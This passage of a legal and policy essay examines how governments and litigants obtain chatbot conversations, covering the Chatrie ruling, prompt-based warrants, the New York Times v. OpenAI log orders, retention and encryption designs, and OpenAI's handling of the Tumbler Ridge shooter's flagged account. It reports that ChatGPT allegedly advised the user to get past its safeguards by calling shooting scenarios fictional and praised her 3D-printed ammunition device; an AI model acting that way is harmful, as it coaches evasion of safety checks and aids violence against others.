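The U.S. Supreme Court extended that reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a week after Schofield's ruling in *Kim*. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

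The government argued that Chatrie had no privacy to invade because he had voluntarily turned on Google's Location History service. The justices disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have held that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

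Kagan's reasoning seems to fit chatbots well. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Chatrie, reads the decision as treating the records that phone apps generate as the user's own. A chat log fits that description better than a location log, since the user wrote half of it and may reread it. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would base Fourth Amendment protection on property rights. That approach would also help ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's terms give them ownership of what they type and what ChatGPT replies.

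Even so, courts could confine *Chatrie* to location data. As Pfefferkorn notes, many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, contrasts that decision with *Chatrie*. A prosecutor could argue that users deliberately send prompts to a company, as they do searches. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) quotes Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, who expected the police to argue that users have no privacy because providers train on their chats. Both arguments are weaker after *Chatrie*, because Google's users had also turned on the service and authorised Google to use the data.

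The decision would not have helped Kim, since the government had a warrant. It matters more when investigators do not get one, because a violation of the Fourth Amendment can keep evidence out of a criminal trial, while a violation of the Stored Communications Act alone does not.

*Chatrie* may also affect arguments about privilege. Four months earlier, Rakoff had concluded that Heppner could not expect his chats to stay confidential, because Anthropic's policy allowed it to collect and disclose them. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a judge could find that a user had a constitutional expectation of privacy but no privilege. Still, if using an app is not the same as sharing information with the company behind it, Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy becomes harder to defend.

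### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

A typical warrant names a suspect's account, but the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, which Forbes reported in October 2025, sought to identify an unknown user from his prompts. Homeland Security Investigations agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites containing child sexual abuse material. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and described some of his prompts and its answers. The agents then asked OpenAI to identify the account that had those exchanges and to supply its other conversations and the associated names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. Winston & Strawn identifies the case as *United States v. Hoehner*, in Maine.

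In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. The agents already had evidence linking one person to the crime, and they asked for the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. Anyone else's account was very unlikely to match.

Pfefferkorn is more worried about what investigators may ask for next. If OpenAI can find the account that entered a particular prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a similar one. After the fire at the landlord's house, the police might ask for everyone who had recently asked ChatGPT how to make a fire look accidental. The list might include the tenant, but also a crime novelist and an insurance investigator. Pfefferkorn gives a similar example of a warrant for everyone who searched for an address, which could catch an arsonist along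 with party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

Court records unsealed in June 2026 show that Google fought one such demand, a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican party headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) reports that Google had cooperated with earlier warrants in the investigation but called this one "grossly overbroad".

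Geofence warrants suggest how quickly such demands can grow. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' devices and said it could no longer comply. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, which would seem to exclude a warrant for everyone who typed a particular prompt. But a company policy does not override a court order, so to refuse such a warrant OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that it was invalid.

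*Chatrie* did not decide whether such warrants are valid. The justices left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each stage of the Google search was sufficiently justified and specific. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the later stages were not. The first defendants to win that argument may still have the evidence used against them. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

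A warrant for a prompt also makes privilege harder to claim. If the novelist had been discussing the same plot with a chatbot at her lawyer's request, to prepare for a copyright suit, she would not know that the police had her chats, and the filter team would not have her lawyer's name. If courts allow these warrants at all, the safest design would be for the provider to give the police only anonymous matches at first, and to release the surrounding conversations only for people whom other evidence connects to the crime.

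### How often governments ask

OpenAI counts government requests for non-content data (account details such as names and payment records) separately from requests for content (prompts, uploads and replies). The 2025 figures come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and the 2026 figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Requests received | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
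|---|---|---|
| Content | 75 | 146 |
| Non-content | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of the 224 non-content requests. It granted one emergency request. These figures exclude demands under national-security law, which the government lets companies report only in broad ranges, in this case 0 to 249.

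The total in the table rose from 309 to 794 in six months. Pfefferkorn puts the total for the second half of 2024 at 71, so requests grew about elevenfold in a year and a half. They are still few for a service that had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Google received 11,000 geofence warrants in a single year, so requests to OpenAI could grow much further. Federal law also requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material when they find it, and in the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. A user's data is therefore much more likely to leave OpenAI because of the company's own detection than because of a warrant.

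Few of the chats that governments obtain become public. In August 2026, Waldvogel and De Vynck of The Washington Post counted 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs (*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). OpenAI disclosed content in response to five times as many government requests in just six months of 2025. The gap is unsurprising because investigations can end without charges, and neither the police nor civil litigants have to present everything they collect. In one teenager's lawsuit, his ChatGPT messages went to the opposing side's expert witness, but his lawyer said they had "no bearing" on how the case ended.

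## The New York Times v. OpenAI: what providers keep and what encryption could hide

A warrant like the one for Richard Kim's records can reach only what the provider still has. OpenAI's data retention became the subject of a public dispute in May 2025, when a judge in a copyright suit ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted.

### An order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on the newspaper's articles. Other newspapers, publishers and authors brought similar suits, which a federal court in Manhattan is handling together. The news organisations also claim that ChatGPT repeats their articles in its answers, so they wanted to see those answers.

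Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, suggested at a hearing in January 2025 that users who heard about the case might delete chats to cover their tracks. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI forced to preserve ChatGPT chats* reports that she denied a preservation order then but asked why OpenAI could not set such chats aside and anonymise them. On May 13 she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

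The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions and API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores. A bank with an exempt account could therefore still have its employees' chats erased, an option unavailable to someone who asked the free version about an eviction.

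OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. In October the company said it was still holding some data from April to September because the Times insisted, but none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only a small legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations, such as complying with a search warrant. A detective with a warrant might therefore still be able to get a chat that the tenant deleted in June 2025.

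The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the Times and its allies call themselves, allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting them after May 13. Their best evidence is that OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats the plaintiffs had selected, because the originals had disappeared. In February 2026, Wang spoke of "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. OpenAI calls the allegations of concealment false, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) Russian news report, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*. If the plaintiffs are right, the order preserved fewer deleted chats than users had reason to fear.

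### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chat logs, then asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million of the tens of billions it held, with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs estimated that such chats make up 0.001 to 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations, which would mean 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

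Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She reasoned that even chats unrelated to the news could bear on the company's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether it competes with the original articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against relevance (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). He relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting who could see the logs. He also held that a judge need not choose the least intrusive form of discovery, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

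The ruling has a sound basis in fairness, because if OpenAI ran the searches, the plaintiffs would have to trust their opponent to find the evidence against it. But OpenAI had also offered to describe the unrelated chats statistically, using software that sorts them by topic, and it complains in its brief that Wang's orders never addressed the proposal. Statistics might have been enough to show how people use ChatGPT without revealing what they wrote.

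In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The number matches two collections, of roughly 10 million and 78 million de-identified chats, which the plaintiffs say OpenAI had searched while telling the court that such searches were impractical. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to tell the jury about the deletions. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) adds that they also want their legal fees. Wang responded by asking both sides for a briefing schedule (order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). By November the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI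 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Users who could not object

The users who wrote the chats were not parties to the case. They could not claim a privilege, because they did not know the sample included their chats. Removing their names also made it harder to notify them. In June 2025 Wang had denied a request from one user, Aidan Hunt, to join the case to oppose the preservation order.

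OpenAI could cite its users' privacy, but only as one factor in deciding whether the demand was proportionate. In its December brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said all parties agreed that the sample contained private and "even privileged" information. It also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over logs from the newspaper's own AI tool, for which the Times had claimed a reporter's privilege. The Times had lawyers in court to make that claim, but a ChatGPT user who had pasted in her lawyer's email had nobody to claim attorney-client privilege for her.

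Stein also distinguished an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, considers that distinction enough to defeat the company's objection. The distinction looks weaker now that the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument about phone users in *Chatrie*, although that decision limits only government searches.

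The Stored Communications Act might have given users stronger protection against civil litigants, but OpenAI's December brief did not cite it. The Act has an exception that lets a provider disclose the contents of communications to protect its own rights or property. It is unclear how that exception applies when the provider is the defendant and does not want to disclose anything.

### What de-identification leaves in

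OpenAI's tool removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. The company told Stein that it had not designed the tool to remove private facts that do not identify anyone by themselves, such as a user's immigration status or finances. The tenant might tell ChatGPT that she works nights at a bakery, that her landlord owns the hardware shop downstairs and that she missed the March rent after a miscarriage. Her neighbours would still recognise her even if the tool deleted every name and address.

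Journalists have identified people from this kind of record before. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and Times reporters traced one set to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. The task was easier because AOL had grouped each person's searches together. A random sample of chats usually separates one person's conversations, although a single long chat can reveal as much as a month of searches. If OpenAI held 40 billion logs, the sample took one in 2,000, and a frequent user with 1,000 conversations had about a 40 percent chance of having at least one included.

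Redacting more of the logs makes them less useful as evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the sample it first produced in December 2025. Wang calculated that this came to over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. A chat is often about the private matter itself, so no tool can remove that matter and leave a useful record. Users therefore depend heavily on the protective order and on the lawyers and experts who must obey it.

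### How long providers keep chats

The table compares the main retention periods. OpenAI's periods come from its statement on the Times case, except for its usual limit for temporary chats. For Anthropic and Google, the table uses the consumer periods they published in 2025.

| Type of chat | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it; up to five years for training copies if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can change this |
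| Deleted | Up to 30 days more | Up to 30 days more, except for data already used in training | Google removes it from the account but may keep copies that reviewers have read |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | 30 days | Up to 72 hours |
| Business | The customer's administrator decides; 30 days for standard API logs; none under zero retention | Depends on the contract and model | The customer's administrator decides |
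| Flagged or reviewed | As long as "legal or security reasons" require | Up to two years; up to seven for the safety scores | Up to three years if a human has reviewed it |

A user who deletes a chat therefore cannot assume it is gone, especially if safety software has flagged it. Google's temporary chats disappear soonest. Anthropic states the clearest limit for flagged chats, which is two years, but that is long enough for most lawsuits to begin. OpenAI's wording sets no limit.

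Some privacy features do not affect retention. In October 2026 OpenAI let users lock chats behind a PIN, which hides those chats from the visible history and search. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that the lock changes neither how the company stores the chats nor whether it trains on them. ChatGPT's desktop program, by contrast, stores conversations on the user's computer by default, according to Fortune (2026). This leaves less for OpenAI to produce under a subpoena, but more for agents to find if they search the user's home.

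### Why monitoring needs records

Under its European privacy policy, OpenAI may monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged" on its services to prevent misuse. Software can check each message as it arrives, but many dangers appear only over time. Someone trying to make a poison might ask for one harmless-looking step a day, or spread the questions over several accounts. To detect the plan, a provider has to compare new requests with earlier ones. It also needs the surrounding conversation to tell whether someone is planning arson or writing a novel about it. It has to keep those records long enough to review an appeal or, as after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, to find out what went wrong.

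Employees and contractors also read chats for reasons other than safety. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, September 2026) described a project for which OpenAI had reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to review logs, some containing personal information. A provider could stop such reviews without giving up any safety monitoring.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American providers, disagreed in 2026 about how much data business customers must let them keep. Anthropic required 30-day retention from business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports. In August it agreed that companies with zero-retention agreements would instead keep the records themselves, on their own servers or with approved cloud providers. Until that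 system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 without retention. OpenAI promised zero retention for its most capable models and announced a different way to detect misuse.

### Discarding, locking and sealing

Under **zero retention**, the provider's computers process the prompt, produce the reply and then discard both, so the provider has no text to hand over if it is later subpoenaed. But the provider could still read the text during processing, and the customer has to trust it not to make a copy.

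**Encryption with keys held by the user** protects what the provider stores. If only the tenant has the key, OpenAI cannot open her old chats and can give the police only scrambled data. Encryption cannot protect a new prompt in the same way, because the model has to read the prompt to answer it.

**Confidential computing** covers that gap. The model runs in a sealed part of the hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the operator cannot read. A typical exchange goes like this:

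1. The user's device asks the server what software it is running, and the chip answers with a signed report (an attestation).
2. The device compares the report with a list of approved software that outsiders can inspect. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
3. The device encrypts the prompt with a key that only the sealed environment can use to unlock it.
4. The model reads the prompt and writes the reply inside the sealed environment. An engineer with full control of the rest of the server sees only scrambled data.
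5. The server sends back the encrypted reply and erases the prompt, or stores it under the user's key.

Apple runs the best-known working service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute. It handles requests to Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, when they are too demanding for a phone. Apple says that the servers keep nothing after replying and that its staff cannot log in to them, and it publishes the software for researchers to examine. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open alternative, calls Apple's system the state of the art but finds Google's equivalent hard to verify, because outsiders cannot inspect either the source code or the finished program.

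A signed report shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of several smaller services, found in May 2026 that one of them, redpill, ran a group of models on development software that let the operator log in remotely. The chip reported this accurately, so a device that checked only for a valid signature would still have sent its prompts. The audit rated another service, Tinfoil, higher because its operator could not use the settings it controlled to reach users' prompts. The hardware can also fail, as academic researchers showed in October 2025 when they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD's sealed environments by attaching a cheap device to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the operator has, although these environments are supposed to keep the operator out.

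### What OpenAI has built so far

In August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI was seriously considering encryption, probably for temporary chats first, but had no timeline (Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025)). In November, during the fight over the 20 million logs, the company put "client-side encryption" on its long-term roadmap and said this would make users' chats inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". It said in the same announcement that automated systems might pass threats to life and other serious risks to a small team of human reviewers (quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025)).

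These promises conflict unless the system can open a conversation to the reviewers when it detects a serious threat. In that case, OpenAI could still read any chat that its software flagged.

The version for businesses avoids the conflict by showing reviewers less. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's related exchanges. The records stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with a key that only the customer has. If the software finds signs of misuse, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI, for instance to appeal. Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

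On November 25, 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, its version of confidential computing, with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Private Inference has no general release date, although the employee leading the project called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". People who use ChatGPT at home, including those who ask it about their legal and medical problems, do not have it yet.

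### What monitoring would survive

Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in a conference talk that safety does not require broad access to users' data (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Comparing the designs shows that he is right about some kinds of monitoring.

| Monitoring | Zero retention | Sealed hardware without records (Apple) | Sealed checks with records under the customer's control (OpenAI) |
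|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a dangerous request | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Software checks a single exchange | Survives | Survives if it runs inside the seal | Survives |
| Aggregate statistics | Survive | Only totals that the sealed software releases | Survive as types and severity of alerts |
| Patterns across exchanges | Mostly lost | Lost | Survive within one customer's records |
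| Linking accounts | Only through account details such as payment data | Mostly lost | Limited between customers with separate keys |
| Human review | Lost, apart from suspected child abuse images | Lost | Only if the customer shares the text |
| Later investigation | Lost | Lost | Only if the customer kept the records and shares them |

Refusals and automated checks can stop the model from helping, which matters most when the answer itself would be dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon. They do much less when the user doesn't need the model's help. If the tenant writes that she will burn down the landlord's house tonight, a refusal does not protect him unless somebody also acts on the message.

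OpenAI's business system leaves the customer to respond to safety alerts. A hospital that receives an alert about an employee can read the chat and call the police. With a consumer account, the customer and the suspect are usually the same person, so the full alert would go to the suspect and OpenAI would see only something like "violence, high severity". OpenAI could close the account, but unless the user shared the chat, it would have little to tell the police and no way to correct a false alarm.

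Providers could build a narrow exception into the encryption, so that the software releases a conversation only when it detects an immediate threat to life. Outsiders could then inspect the conditions for release, which they cannot do with an ordinary provider's internal rules. But someone would still have to choose how certain the software must be, and its mistakes would expose innocent people's chats. The exception also would not help investigators who learn months later that a conversation mattered. Losing records can hurt users too, because a complete log might have shown that the tenant's message about a fire was a line from her novel.

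### Could a court order the seal broken?

A provider generally cannot hand over text it cannot read, so the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* treats sealed hardware as a practical but incomplete substitute for legal protection. Text may leave the hardware for a chatbot's long-term memory, an outside tool or a human safety review, and copies may remain on the user's device. Sealed hardware would not have helped Heppner, whose chats the FBI found in a search of his home.

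In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, Barczentewicz warns that a court or government could also order a provider to weaken its protections for future conversations. Wang's May 2025 order was a mild example, since it required OpenAI to stop honouring its promise to delete conversations. But stopping deletion is much easier than redesigning a sealed system, and American law has not settled how far a court can go. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the demand when it found another way in. In Britain, the government can secretly order companies to keep users' data accessible. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption there in February 2025 after reports of such an order.

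Barczentewicz concludes that technical protections won't last without legal ones, and that technical protections also strengthen the case for a privilege. Rakoff's reasoning about Anthropic's privacy policy would be hard to apply to a company that cannot read its users' chats. Sealed hardware would also weaken the argument that a provider's access to chats takes them outside the Stored Communications Act.

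## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was not reported

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because of her conversations about gun violence. Some of the employees who had read them wanted to tell the police, but the company decided not to. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Encryption had not hidden her messages from OpenAI, and no privilege stopped the company from reporting them, but no statute in Canada or the United States required it to.

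### From detection to the ban

The fullest public description of the company's monitoring is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement from April. An account can go through four steps:

1. **Detection:** Software scans messages and behaviour. It includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), blocklists, and tools that compare uploads with known illegal files. In June 2025 it flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit that Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes.
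2. **Human review:** Trained staff read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, because software often misjudges intent. About a dozen employees reviewed Van Rootselaar's conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).
3. **Account action:** OpenAI can dismiss the flag or ban the user, who may appeal. It banned Van Rootselaar.
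4. **Referral:** A few serious cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It considered a referral for Van Rootselaar and decided against one.

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and the software meant to recognise returning users missed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to investigators. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting. The Next Web's statement that "the detection worked" is true only of the first account. A ban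 by itself can make a dangerous user harder to monitor, because reviewers have no history for a new account that nobody has connected to the old one.

Most of what the public knows about the internal disagreement comes from the press and the plaintiffs. Mother Jones (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that staff debated whether to notify the police and that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold. In lawsuits filed in September, the plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team overruled the safety staff. They make the claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they don't yet have direct evidence. The global affairs team handles public relations and answers to Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part, and said that the investigators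 report to Kwon himself. In the quoted statement, he does not dispute that reviewers recommended a report.

### "Credible and imminent"

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. A threat is credible if the user might carry it out, and imminent if that might happen soon. The company seems to have looked for a target, a means and a time in the conversation itself. The tenant gives all three if she writes that she will burn down her landlord's house tonight with the petrol in her garage. A user who spends weeks describing shootings at an unnamed school may be more dangerous than she is, even without giving any of these details.

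In her letter, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing all of these details. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive the software is to signs of violence.

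The April statement repeated the flexible criteria but kept the words "imminent and credible". OpenAI had therefore changed the evidence it required, but not the risk it said it was looking for. But Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. If she had no date in mind in June, the danger may have been credible without being imminent in the ordinary sense. OpenAI said it would now report such an account, which suggests that it reads "imminent" loosely. Similarly, the Supreme Court of Canada required urgency in *Smith v. Jones* but set no deadline.

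In the letter, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so at least part of the revision probably came before the shooting. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had kept the conversations from the banned account. OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to the serious cases it had already closed, and any provider that loosens its criteria ought to do this.

A looser test would also lead to more false reports. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts with violent conversations, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. If the test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others, the police would receive nine reports of real threats and about 100 false ones. The people wrongly reported might include novelists, frightened students and users describing violence committed against them.

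Users can also disguise a plan as fiction. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by calling mass-shooting scenarios fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If so, reviewers cannot rely on such labels, although most people who say they are writing a story are telling the truth.

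### What American law lets a provider disclose

If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI may not disclose a user's messages unless an exception applies. One exception lets a provider give them to a "governmental entity" when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider does not need a warrant or even a request from the police. The Act permits this disclosure but does not require it, so a provider that doesn't report a threat does not violate the Act, however clear the threat. Users can sue a provider that knowingly discloses their messages without a valid exception.

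The emergency exception fits a threat to attack a school tomorrow better than one that may take months to develop. A company that reported every credible but distant danger might go beyond what the Act allows, so providers have a legal reason to require that a threat be imminent before they report it.

The exception also does not clearly cover a report to the RCMP, because the Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. OpenAI could have told the FBI, which could have alerted its Canadian counterparts. It could also have given the RCMP Van Rootselaar's name and account details without her messages, since the Act restricts disclosure of such records only when the recipient is an American agency. That might have been enough for an officer to visit her.

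The Act may not apply. On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal trial judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT. She was deciding whether to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed. OpenAI's failure to prove the point in one motion does not settle it, and other litigants can still argue, as Pfefferkorn does, that the Act protects prompts. Either way, the Act could not have prevented a report in a true emergency, because it permits such disclosures where it applies.

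### The families' lawsuits

Cia Edmonds filed the first claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026, on behalf of her daughter Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar had shot three times. Edmonds alleges that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter’s long-range planning of a mass casualty event" and did nothing, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. On April 29, families of seven victims, including Gebala's, sued in federal court in California, where damages can be higher. According to Newsday, the claims that the town's families were planning included wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

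Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on September 2. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation. The province then brought its own suit. By November there were 41 lawsuits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

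OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve its police, schools, gun rules and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was in California, and that British Columbia's law might let some families recover little more than funeral costs. On November 18 OpenAI added that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has also denied such a duty in a Florida case over a 2025 university shooting.

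### Could *Tarasoff* apply to a provider?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff*, in which California's Supreme Court created a therapist's duty to protect. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist's role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist", according to McIntyre.

Some of the people at OpenAI who had read the conversations wanted to call the police. This is uncomfortably similar to *Tarasoff*, where the psychologist who had spoken to the patient wanted him confined and a superior overruled him. Justice Mosk thought therapists should not have to foresee violence, but even he would have held them liable when they had actually predicted it.

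Knowledge of a danger is not enough, however. In 2021 California's Supreme Court confirmed that a plaintiff alleging a failure to protect must first show a special relationship, so Stacey has to persuade the court that OpenAI had one with Van Rootselaar. A therapist examines patients individually, keeps notes, and can change their treatment or seek to have them committed. OpenAI had far less control over Van Rootselaar, and gave up most of what it had when it closed her account. But it had a fuller record of her thoughts than many therapists would have, and it had set up a team to assess this kind of danger.

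Stacey could lose the case even if the court accepts this argument. California's legislature has narrowed *Tarasoff*, making a therapist liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he soon killed a five-year-old boy. The state's supreme court found no duty to warn, because he had not identified a particular child. If, in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described shootings without indicating a school, even a licensed therapist might not have been liable for failing to warn.

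The plaintiffs have a stronger claim if they can prove that ChatGPT helped her. A company generally owes a duty of care for harm that its own product causes, whether or not it has a special relationship with anyone. Mother Jones reported in November that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute" and suggested how to improve it. A claim based on such exchanges concerns what ChatGPT wrote, so winning it would not establish that a provider has to report what a user tells it.

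If courts applied *Tarasoff* only to dangers that a company knows about, providers would also have an incentive to avoid liability by employing fewer reviewers or sealing their users' chats. If OpenAI's software for business customers reported only "violence, high severity", a court would have to decide whether the company then knew enough to owe anyone a warning. Making providers liable for what they *should* have noticed would remove that incentive, but would require them to monitor all their users.

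### The chat logs in court

OpenAI wanted Van Rootselaar's chats to stay sealed, while the victims and the province wanted them made public. Corley ruled against the company, The Canadian Press reports. She found no compelling reason to keep all of them secret, partly because the press had already published many of the exchanges, and ordered their release on December 8. Advice about making explosives and other weapons will stay sealed for now.

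OpenAI had also cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP investigation. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for sealing, and that no person or institution there had claimed a privacy interest. Van Rootselaar was dead and could not object. OpenAI, which the messages might embarrass, was the only party arguing to keep them secret. It is separately challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

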